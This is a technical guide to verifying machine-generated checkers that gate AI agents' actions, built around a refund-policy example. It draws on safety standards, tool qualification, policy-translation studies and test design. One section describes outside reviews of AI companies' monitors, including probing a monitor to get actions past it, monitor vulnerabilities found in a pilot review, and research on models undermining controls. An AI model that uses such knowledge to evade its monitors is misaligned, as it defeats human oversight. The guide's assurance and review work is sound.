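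A colleague who writes the expected verdicts for days 29, 30 and 31 without seeing the refund function has technical independence. She lacks managerial independence if her boss has promised to launch the agent on Monday and can overrule her. If the agent project also pays for her hours, the review may end when the project's managers need the money for something else.

Technical independence applies to tools as well as people. Under IEEE 1012, reviewers should use their own analysis and test tools, or test any shared tool for errors that could hide faults in the product. A checker's generator is a shared tool if the reviewer also uses it to verify the checker.

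IEEE 1012 also describes forms of review that differ in how independent they are. The classical form has full independence of all three kinds, and regulations generally require it where a failure could kill people. In the embedded form, the developer's own employees review the work alongside the people who produce it, and they have minimal independence of every kind.

DO-178C sets a narrower condition. Where an objective requires independent verification, someone other than the item's developer must do it, or a tool must do the equivalent. The developer and the verifier may share a manager and a budget. Quality assurance staff who find problems also need the authority to make sure that developers correct them.

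The tables in Annex A of DO-178C mark which objectives require independence, but published counts of these objectives differ. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the higher counts below. The lower counts are also widely quoted.

| Software level | All objectives | With independence, higher count | With independence, lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 21 | 18 |
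| C | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 5 | 2 |

The two counts differ by three at every level, which suggests that people are applying different counting rules to the same tables. Anyone planning a review should work from Annex A itself, because a total does not identify which tasks need a second person. On either count, fewer than half the objectives require independence, even at Level A. At Level C, the five objectives in the lower count all concern quality assurance, so programmers may test their own code. A shop that copied Level C for its refund gate would therefore have no rule against letting the generator supply the tests.

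IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor, and ranks safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. ISO 26262 does the same for road vehicles, from ASIL A to ASIL D. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the project's evidence supports its claim to be safe. Both standards specify how independent that assessor must be.

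| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A different person |
| SIL 2 | A different person, or a different department for novel or complex designs |
| SIL 3 | A different department, or a different organisation for novel or complex designs |
| SIL 4 | A different organisation |
| ASIL A | None specified |
| ASIL B | Assessment recommended; if done, by a different person |
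| ASIL C | A person outside the team who reports to a different direct superior |
| ASIL D | A person independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, IEC 61508 allows a choice of assessor and favours the more independent one where a company lacks experience with similar designs, or where the design or technology is new. A company's first generated checker would often meet at least one of these conditions, even if its code is short.

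These standards do not apply to an online shop, whose gate can lose money but will not injure anyone. The shop can still apply the same principle and make the reviewer more independent when more money is at risk. If the payment provider limits refunds to $2,000 a day, a colleague from another team may be independent enough. If the gate releases payments of a million dollars, the reviewer should have a separate manager and budget, and the power to stop the launch.

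### Qualify the generator or verify its output

Before anyone reviews a generated checker, the project has to decide whether to rely on the generator. It can establish that the generator is reliable enough for people to skip some checks on its output, which engineers call tool qualification. Or it can assume nothing about the generator's reliability and verify each checker as if an unknown programmer had submitted it.

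EASA's guidance refers developers to Section 12.2 of DO-178C for the rules on tools. A tool needs qualification if a project uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate work that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to qualify it. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, and the level required depends on both the software's level and the harm the tool could do.

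| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the project also omits other work because of the result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that writes a monitor belongs in the first row. At this level, companies have qualified conventional code generators such as SCADE Suite KCG, which turns diagrams of control logic into C code. The diagrams have a defined meaning, so engineers can state the correct output for each construct and test the tool against it. They can also inspect the tool's design and source code.

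Little of the evidence needed to qualify a tool is available for a language model. Its input is ordinary English, in which a phrase such as "within 30 days" can be read in several ways. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights that no engineer wrote to meet a particular requirement, so there is no design to trace from requirement to code. A qualification also applies to a particular version and use, and the supplier of a hosted model may change the model. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was stricter and allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified.

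ISO 26262 leads to the same choice through a "tool confidence level" that combines two judgements. The first, tool impact, is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second, error detection, is the project's confidence that it would prevent or catch a malfunction's effects, rated TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything lower).

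A tool rated TI1 always has confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. With TI2, the level is TCL1 for TD1, TCL2 for TD2 and TCL3 for TD3. A model that writes a safety monitor is TI2, so its confidence level depends only on how the project checks the code afterwards. An independent reading of the code, tests derived from the requirements and coverage measurements may justify TD1 and make qualification unnecessary. A project that only reruns the generator's own test cases has a weak case for anything better than TD3, since the SWE-CC audit showed that passing such tests guarantees little. At TCL3 and ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard, so the project again faces the difficulty of qualifying a language model.

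Verifying the output is usually the only practical option for a language model. A monitor is a small program with a stated purpose, so it is far easier to examine than the model. The monitor's verification still has to be complete, because EASA expects developers to satisfy every objective for the software's level, and a second reading of the code covers only some of them.

For the refund gate, a reviewer would first write tests from rules R1 to R4 without looking at the function, then trace each rule to the lines that enforce it. This exposes the error in R3, because the rule mentions total refunds and no line reads an earlier refund. Tracing each line back to a rule exposes conditions that the generator added, such as the banking checker's incomplete list of permitted operations. The reviewer would also measure which conditions her tests exercised, examine the code that supplies the dates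 and amounts, and record which version of the gate she had approved.

The most obvious remaining objection to this course is cost. The SWE-CC checkers alone run to about 35,000 lines, and a generator can produce another set faster than people can read the first. The economic case for runtime assurance depends on a monitor being much cheaper to develop and assure than the function it guards. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this will hold when the function uses machine learning. The shop should write the gate by hand if that costs less than reviewing a generated one.

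People also miss errors. The two engineers who audited SWE-CC disagreed about nine checkers, or 6% of their sample. With only one reviewer, whether those nine were released would have depended on who read them. A second reviewer helps, but if the same plausible code convinces both, comparing their verdicts will not reveal the mistake.

A project may also give credit to the generator without noticing. A reviewer who uses the model's summary of the policy, accepts its list of test cases or asks it to explain a difficult line has let the model influence the evidence. The project can use this material only after a person has verified it against the policy. The same applies to a conventional tool that replaces a human check, because it falls under one of the two lower rows of the DO-330 table. A strong technical record does not settle whether a project can give a tool credit. ESBMC, a program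 that searches other programs for errors, has won 43 awards at verification and testing competitions. Its developers' paper, *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), still lists compliance with safety standards among the tool's open challenges.

A team with many checkers can reduce the work by having the model write rules in a restricted language, such as AgentSpec's, and using a conventional program to enforce them. The team can assure that program once and verify a few lines per rule. This does not help if the language cannot express the policy. R3, for example, needs a running total of earlier refunds, so a language without access to past payments could not express it.

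### Outside review of AI developers' monitors

AI companies use monitors to oversee their own agents, which can write code, use tools and reach internal systems. In September 2026, several companies promised to let outsiders examine their safety work, but few of the many activities covered by these promises amount to reviewing a monitor.

Reviewers of a monitor's code check which actions the monitor receives, what happens if it crashes, and who can turn it off. They then try to get an action past it. This differs from evaluating a model, where evaluators give the model tasks and record what it can do, or whether it deceives them. A model can pass every behavioural test while the company's monitor has a serious fault, because a well-behaved model never triggers the fault. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend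 as much on a company's procedures and controls, including whether its monitors cover all deployments, as on the model.

Even model evaluations often get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, received four business days with OpenAI's model Astra before its release, though OpenAI had agreed to five. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

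In the clearest example of a monitor review, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. The access to code mattered because tests of a finished model's answers would not normally reveal such faults.

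By the standards of IEEE 1012, the pilot had considerable technical independence but less managerial independence. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let the company redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The findings apply to the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They could do so by testing the repaired code on a second visit.

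The wider promises followed a September 12 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". On September 29, executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In these promises "embedded" describes outsiders who work inside the company, but in IEEE 1012 it describes the developer's own staff, so the word alone does not establish how independent a reviewer is.

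Funding was the first point of dispute after Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now but wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such evaluators, what information they should see or how they should report.

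On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Their minimum conditions exclude any evaluator that a frontier AI company owns or governs, that has other significant business with such a company, or whose payment depends on its findings. Accenture has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Whether Accenture meets the letter's conditions therefore depends on how large that other business is, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

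Critics of paid auditing doubt that rules about individual contracts are enough. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors with credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if a rating disappointed them. Assigning auditors at random would remove that choice, but Scholl notes that it would also remove the competition that supporters of an auditing market expect to improve the tests. The comparison is strongest where a company can replace its auditor freely, as AI companies can today.

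METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it is more financially independent than a firm paid by the company it reviews. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the preceding six months, partly to evaluate monitoring systems. It still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

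In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. In November, METR also published a report on how quickly Anthropic develops its models. That report was separate from the access arrangement and did not review a monitor, but it shows how a company can limit what the public learns from an outside review. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them as necessary to protect commercial information and avoid showing other developers how to speed up.

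On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, including Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs inside the company, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These questions are mainly about models. The last one bears on what a monitor could catch, but answering it does not require reviewing the monitor's code. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

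Assessors have less access to staff than Altman's promise suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The restriction could matter a great deal in a monitor review, because an engineer who knows that a monitor skips a certain kind of job may not be on the list, and the assessors would have no reason to ask for her.

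Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but concludes that the programme falls short of employee-level access. The terms he quotes limit publication but cover source code and monitoring systems, so they allow the kind of review that METR and Redwood piloted in the summer. Whether outsiders can rely on the result will depend on whether the assessors name the version they examined, retest the repairs and disclose where OpenAI removed text.

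## Checking that the written constraints were translated correctly

Reviewers of a generated checker should start with the policy. Translating it into code can drop a clause or one of its conditions without causing an error message, and tests based on the same misreading won't reveal the omission.

### Reviewing a policy clause by clause

The reviewer needs the policy, a list of the data the checker will receive, and access to the policy's owner, the person who can decide what it means. Before she opens the code, she does four things:

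1. She numbers every clause. A sentence with two obligations gets two numbers, and each exception gets its own.
2. She marks each clause as encoded, partly encoded or not encodable, judging by what the available data would allow. She corrects the marks later, when she can see what the code does.
3. She takes every ambiguity to the owner and writes down the answer.
4. She writes one case per clause that the checker must accept and one that it must refuse.

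A clause marked "not encodable" stays on the list, with the name of whoever will enforce it instead. For example, if the shop's policy requires the agent to be courteous, the list might assign that clause to an employee who reads a sample of chats each week.

When a written rule can be read in two ways, testing can't show which reading is right, so asking the rule's owner can matter more than any test. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires an agent to list the details of a change and get a "yes" from the customer before it alters a booking. If the agent lists three changes and the customer says yes once, it is unclear from the policy whether that yes covers all three. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often an unguarded agent's changes broke the policy under each reading, and found a violation rate of 66.3% if every change needs its own yes and 36.8% if one yes covers all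 the changes listed.

The refund policy has a similar gap in R4, which requires a recorded approval for any refund above $500. An agent could split a $900 refund into two of $450, and neither would need approval. The wording allows this, but the owner probably did not intend it.

### Applying the review to R3

R3 reads, "Total refunds on the order never exceed the sum paid." The word "total" means that the checker needs data on earlier refunds, so the reviewer looks for it in the list of data before reading any code. The function `allow_refund` receives an order, a request and the approvals. If the order record has no refund history, the function can only partly encode R3.

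She then asks the owner whether "the sum paid" includes the delivery charge, and whether a refund counts once the shop approves it or only once it has sent the money. Suppose the owner says that delivery is included and that refunds count on approval. Both answers go into the specification.

Next come the cases. The table uses an $80 order, delivered ten days ago, and assumes that the request meets the other three rules.

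| Word tested | Request | Required verdict | Verdict of `allow_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "exceed" | $80, no earlier refund | Accept | Accept |
| "exceed" | $80.01, no earlier refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| "total" | $30 after a refund of $50 | Accept | Accept |
| "total" | $30.01 after a refund of $50 | Refuse | Accept |
| "on the order" | $60 after a refund of $50 on a different order | Accept | Accept |

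The fourth case exposes the mistake because the function ignores the earlier $50. The third case becomes useful after the repair, because a function that adds up the refunds but uses `>=` instead of `>` would wrongly reject the last $30.

One violating case per clause is therefore a minimum, and the choice of case matters. A reviewer who tried only $80.01 with no earlier refund would see the correct verdict and wrongly mark R3 as encoded. She can find a better case by imagining a simpler, wrong version of the clause, such as "no refund exceeds the sum paid", and looking for a case where the two versions give different verdicts. This is easier before she has seen the code, because someone who has just read `request.amount > order.amount_paid` will tend to think of amounts above $80.

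### Translations that run but mean something else

Some generators write rules in a policy language, such as Rego or Cedar, instead of Python. Each rule permits or forbids an action, and a separate engine applies the rules to every request. Other generators write logical formulas for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. The tools for these languages can find syntax errors, unknown names and some contradictions, but they do not compare a rule with the English sentence it came from.

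Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe four errors in generated Rego that the compiler accepts:

- The code contains no active prohibition. It refuses by default whatever no rule allows, but a prohibition such as "no refunds on sale items" needs its own rule, or a general permission will let those items through.
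- A condition disappears. "Managers may view records for their team" becomes permission to view all records.
- A named person becomes a role, so "the assigned nurse" turns into any nurse.
- The default refusal is missing. The engine then returns "undefined" for a request that no rule covers, and some software treats that as permission.

One study compared a single prompt with a pipeline that breaks each sentence into fields, such as who may do what and under which condition, and then checks the fields against a list of valid values. The pipeline produced correct code for 50.3% of 372 access rules, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Among rules that forbid something, the pipeline got the prohibition right in 87.5% of cases and the single prompt in 37.5%.

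"Correct" here means that the code compiled, met a style checker's rules and passed two tests, one where it should accept and one where it should refuse. About half the rules failed even this standard. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy note that code can meet it without fully matching the policy's intent. The pipeline also generates the tests and repairs them when they fail, so if the code and the tests share the same misreading of a rule, the error could go undetected.

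A solver can correctly evaluate the formula it receives and still return the same verdict for a mistranslated rule as for the right one. Suppose a model translates R2 as "days since delivery ≥ 30" when it should be "≤ 30". If someone asks the solver whether any request can satisfy the rule, the answer is yes for both versions. Similarly, a model could mistranslate R3 by confusing "this refund does not exceed the sum paid" with "all refunds together do not exceed the sum paid", which give the same verdict on every first refund. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls this verdict-preserving unfaithfulness.

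### Comparing two translations

Solvers are more useful for comparing translations with each other. The reviewer asks the solver whether any input would make two formulas disagree. If such an input exists, the solver can supply an example, and if it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the two versions of R3, the example might be an order of $80, an earlier refund of $50 and a new request for $50.

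This check requires a second translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a model to turn a rule into a formula, turn the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and turn that English into a second formula. A solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, a model reads all four texts and identifies the first step that lost meaning. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and compares again, for up to three rounds.

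They tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas were equivalent.

| Rules | Translating model | Diagnosing model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% |
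| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1% | 94.7% |

GPT diagnosed its own errors poorly. It attributed them to the first step in 83% of rounds on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, so the system kept redoing the whole chain. Having Claude diagnose the errors instead fixed most of this problem.

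An equivalence check is useful to a reviewer only if the rules that pass it are also faithful to the original text. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, smaller language model to compare each rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model labeled the two texts unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the equivalence check as for rules that passed. It still flagged about 16% of the rules that passed. There is little sign that the repair loop, which stops when two formulas agree, produced agreement without accuracy. Where each model diagnosed its own work, the flagged share of passing rules rose by about two percentage points for one combination of model and legal code and changed by less than one point for the other three.

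One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, three had a detail wrong and eight were faithful, so most of the alarms in this small sample were false. None of the 25 formulas seriously distorted its rule, so the sample doesn't show how well the method catches serious errors.

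In the roundtrip, the solver compares the first formula with a copy made from it, never with the original rule. A mistake in a later step therefore causes a false alarm when the first formula is right. More importantly, if the first formula is wrong and the later steps are accurate, they reproduce the error and the check passes. Suppose the first translation of R3 drops the word "total". The back-translation will read "a refund may not exceed the sum paid", the second formula will encode that sentence, and the solver will find that the two formulas match. A person comparing the back-translation with R3 could notice the missing word, so the back-translation is worth reading even when the formulas agree.

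A fixed vocabulary can hide an omission in the same way. The formulas in this experiment could use only the terms in a prepared list for each legal code. If a list for the refund policy had no term for earlier refunds, no translation could express R3, however many a model generated.

### Sampling several translations

Translating the original rule several times avoids some of this problem, because each attempt starts from the policy's own words. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, ask a model for ten translations of each text and use a solver to group the equivalent ones. They then measure the disagreement as entropy:

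entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of group i. For ten equally weighted translations, using natural logarithms, the entropy is zero if all fall into one group, about 0.33 if they split nine to one, and about 0.69 if they split five to five. When entropy is low, the system takes a translation from the largest group, and when it is moderate, a model chooses between the two largest groups. When entropy is high, the system tries to merge the leading translations or discards the text.

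Hou and colleagues use the selected translations to train a smaller model. On its first attempt, this model matched the reference translation for 44.1% of texts in a logic benchmark, a modest gain over the 39.9% for the same model trained without this selection.

A split among the translations may be more useful to a reviewer than the winning translation. If five translations of R2 include day 30 and five exclude it, the wording is probably unclear, and the owner should decide what it means rather than leave it to a vote. But if all ten translations share the same misreading, the entropy is zero and the system reports no uncertainty.

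Singh and colleagues compared several methods on 950 translations, 260 of which were wrong but gave the right solver verdict. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a correct translation above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agreement among five samples scored 0.863. A model they trained to recognise faithful translations scored 0.961, or 0.955 after they removed problems whose text also appeared in its training data. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5, because the correct and wrong translations gave the same verdict.

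On a smaller set of 488 translations, the roundtrip method scored 0.578, while the trained model scored 0.950. This fits the weakness described above, since a faithful back-translation preserves a reversed sign. The comparison favours the trained model, which had learned from thousands of labelled translations. A translation counted as correct only if it was equivalent to one reference formula, which may not capture everything in the original text.

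### What NOMOS checks before a rule runs

NOMOS turns a written policy into a gate that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls. Only one of its four stages uses a language model. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses, and then the model proposes rules for them five times. The model must choose each condition from a prepared vocabulary, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and name the tools to which the condition applies. It cannot write free-form code. Ordinary code then checks every proposed rule, keeps those that enough of the five attempts agree on, and writes them to a file, each with the policy sentence it came from.

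The checks look for rules that could not work. The model generated 79 candidate rules for an airline policy and 53 for a retail policy.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads information that the tool call does not contain | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
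| The rule applies to every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The first defect came from a retail clause that requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked all tools, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past that point. The check exempted those two tools and left the rest of the rule unchanged.

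Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after the checks, the vote and the merging of duplicates. To find out what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues processed a separate batch of candidates without any of them. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five resulting retail rules could not function.

These checks use the rule, the tool descriptions and two small tables about the vocabulary. They don't use the policy text, so they can show that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy. For example, one telecom clause required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", and the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every check even though it reversed the clause.

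Yu and colleagues caught the reversed rule with a different test. They replayed the rules over recorded conversations of an agent working without a gate, and counted how many calls each rule would have refused in conversations where the agent completed its task. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, which exceeds the 90% threshold above which the system flags a rule. The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, so the fault lay in pairing the condition with the payment request tool.

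The replay finds only rules that block nearly everything. One airline rule enforces the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" by blocking every call to the tool that changes flights. But the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if the flights stay the same, which uses the same tool. Yu and colleagues found four wrongful refusals of this kind in the calls they reviewed, but the replay did not flag the rule.

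Comparing the gate with a second set of rules didn't reveal the fault either. The reference set of 16 airline rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand contains the same overly broad rule, and it agreed with all 228 of the gate's airline refusals. The researchers found the false refusals only after a language model judged the refused calls against the full policy and they compared its objections with the records. A clause review would have caught the problem if its accepting case for the cabin clause had been a basic economy passenger who wants a better seat on the same flight.

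### Counting the clauses that nobody encoded

With the gate in place, the share of an agent's changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured these rates with the hand-written reference sets of 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the shop, so a change that breaks a policy clause outside those sets counts as compliant.

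To find out what the reference sets missed, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 recorded changes against the full policy. It flagged 14 that the reference checker had passed, all under clauses that the checker did not encode. In some of these changes, the agent had changed a flight's origin or destination, failed to recalculate a price, or cancelled a booking for a reason that the insurance did not cover. The checker had correctly applied the rules it did have.

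The judge was not reliable enough to settle each case. In a second pass, it saw only the encoded clauses and disagreed with the checker 77 times. According to the records, the judge was wrong in 30 of those cases, and another 43 depended on how the confirmation clause was read. Some of the 14 flags may therefore be mistaken. They still point to specific clauses, and a reviewer with a numbered list can check in minutes whether the checker has no rule for them.

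The audit also led Yu and colleagues to add two retail rules to the reference set, one on where a refund may be sent and one on exchanging an item for itself. The measured violation rate under the gate then rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. Anyone reporting a violation rate should therefore also give the number of clauses it covers and the total number in the policy. The compiler had proposed rules for only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Outsiders can inspect the published rules, but they cannot repeat the compilation because the company that built NOMOS has not released the software.

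Hand-coded guardrails can leave even larger gaps. MedAgentBench, which tests agents that work with patient records, has no safety policy of its own, so Hong and colleagues wrote one with 88 rules for their experiments. They hand-coded guardrails for 23 of those rules. They recorded no unsafe runs with the guardrails on, but that result leaves the other 65 rules untested.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate the same policy into Cedar. A program checked the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the text. The researchers also added technical constraints taken from the software of Hong and colleagues. They then replayed the recorded runs against the Cedar rules. Among runs where the hand-written guardrails had been on, the Cedar rules still blocked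 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 in which a prompt tried to provoke a violation.

Mondl and colleagues attribute these blocks to broader coverage of the policy. That is plausible, but rules that refuse too much could also produce a high block rate. In one set of ordinary tasks, 89 runs tried to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules blocked every one, as would a rule that refused all writes. Someone would have to label which writes the policy permits to tell the two explanations apart.

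The size of the improvement is also unclear. Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover more than 23 of the 88, but their main text gives no count. The comments in their code list rules for 16 numbered clauses and describe the policy as having 56 bullet points, so the two studies may use different units. A shared list of numbered clauses would have made the comparison simple.

The same comments are otherwise a good model for a coverage record. They list five privacy clauses, including one against pasting full patient records, that the rules omit because they depend on the wording of the agent's replies. They also note that one clause is only partly encoded, so the next reviewer can decide whether that is enough. The original software checked the hospital database to confirm that a patient existed before it accepted an entry. The Cedar rules cannot query a live database during a replay,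 so they require only that the patient's details appeared earlier in the run.

### When the specification is wrong

A complete translation can still fail if the specification contains a mistake, and even experts make such mistakes. Lola is a language for writing monitors that read a stream of sensor values, such as an aircraft's position and speed. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, 2021) extends Lola so that engineers can state what a monitor assumes and what its results must satisfy, and have a solver test those statements. Applying this to monitor specifications from aviation revealed safety-critical errors, ranging from complex mistakes in an algorithm to a wrong default value.

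A formula that refers to the previous reading needs a default for when there isn't one yet. R3 also needs one, because a first request has no earlier refunds, and the total should start at zero. If the refund history fails to load, the specification should treat that as a separate case and have the gate fail closed, because a total of zero would make every request look like the first.

The mathematician Terence Tao has described an inequality that was formalised incorrectly because of integer division. In many formal and programming languages, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so 1/2 equals 0. A formula that looks like the original can therefore express a different, perhaps much weaker, claim. A proof of that claim can be correct and pass a computer's check, so the reader has to know how the language defines division to notice the mistake.

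The refund function has a similar problem. In Python, `.days` gives the whole days in a time difference and drops the remaining hours. If the shop stores exact times, a request made 30 days and 23 hours after delivery counts as day 30. The owner may want that, or may mean calendar days, which can give a different answer for a parcel delivered late in the evening. To write an accepting and a violating case with times of day, the owner would have to decide which meaning is intended.

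Some ambiguities appear only when people look at real outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of EvalGen, a tool for building checkers of language model outputs. EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote several checkers for each, as Python code or as instructions to a judge. The user graded a sample of outputs, and the tool kept the checkers that agreed best with the grades. The nine practitioners who tried it added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they had already accepted. The researchers called this criteria drift. People had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading.

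The finding applies less directly to a refund policy. EvalGen's users were deciding what they wanted while they used the tool, whereas R1 to R4 were written before the agent handled its first request. Seeing the agent refund $100 on an $80 order does not make that refund acceptable. The study was also small and covered only one tool, with the models available at the time.

Fixed rules can still turn out to be unclear. In the NOMOS audit, 24 disagreements between the checker and the judge depended on whether one "yes" covers several changes. The policy's wording was fixed, but only recorded conversations showed how often the question would arise. A shop might learn in its first week that carriers sometimes mark a parcel as delivered and then take it back to the depot, a case R1 does not address.

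The shop should respond differently from EvalGen's users, who could change their criteria whenever an output changed their minds. A reviewer who sees the refund gate refuse dozens of polite customers on day 31 might start reading "within 30 days" more generously. She should take the question to the owner instead. If the owner changes the rule, the new wording replaces the frozen version of the specification and gets its own accepting and violating cases before anyone edits the code.

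## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

Once the policy's owner has settled what each clause means, a reviewer can state the right verdict for any request and count how often the refund gate gives a different one. To do this, she needs a test set, which is a set of requests that have known verdicts and were not available to the generator.

She picks some of these requests because they are likely to expose a fault, and draws the rest at random from real traffic to estimate how often the gate errs. The two groups need separate scores. If the gate misjudges two of 40 requests in the first group, she has found two failures, but she can't conclude that its error rate is 5%, because those requests aren't a random sample of what customers send.

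### Choosing cases that are likely to fail

Every limit in the policy needs a test case on each side of it and one exactly on it, such as refunds of $499.99, $500 and $500.01 without an approval. The size of the numbers can matter too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the checkers that assign rewards when companies train language models. One such checker for mathematics accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, an error that tests with only small numbers would have missed.

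Other faults appear when a field is missing, has the wrong type or contains text that only looks right. The table applies such cases to `allow_refund`. It assumes that the owner wants the gate to refuse any request with a missing, invalid or negative value, and that each request otherwise satisfies R1 to R4.

| Kind of case | Request | Right verdict | Result of `allow_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | The delivery date is blank | Refuse | Stops with an error |
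| Wrong type | The amount is NaN ("not a number") | Refuse | Accepts |
| Impossible value | The amount is −$50 | Refuse | Accepts |
| Look-alike string | The status is "Delivered", with a capital D | Accept | Refuses |
| Look-alike string | The request number is 1042, and the approval is stored as the text "1042" | Accept | Refuses |

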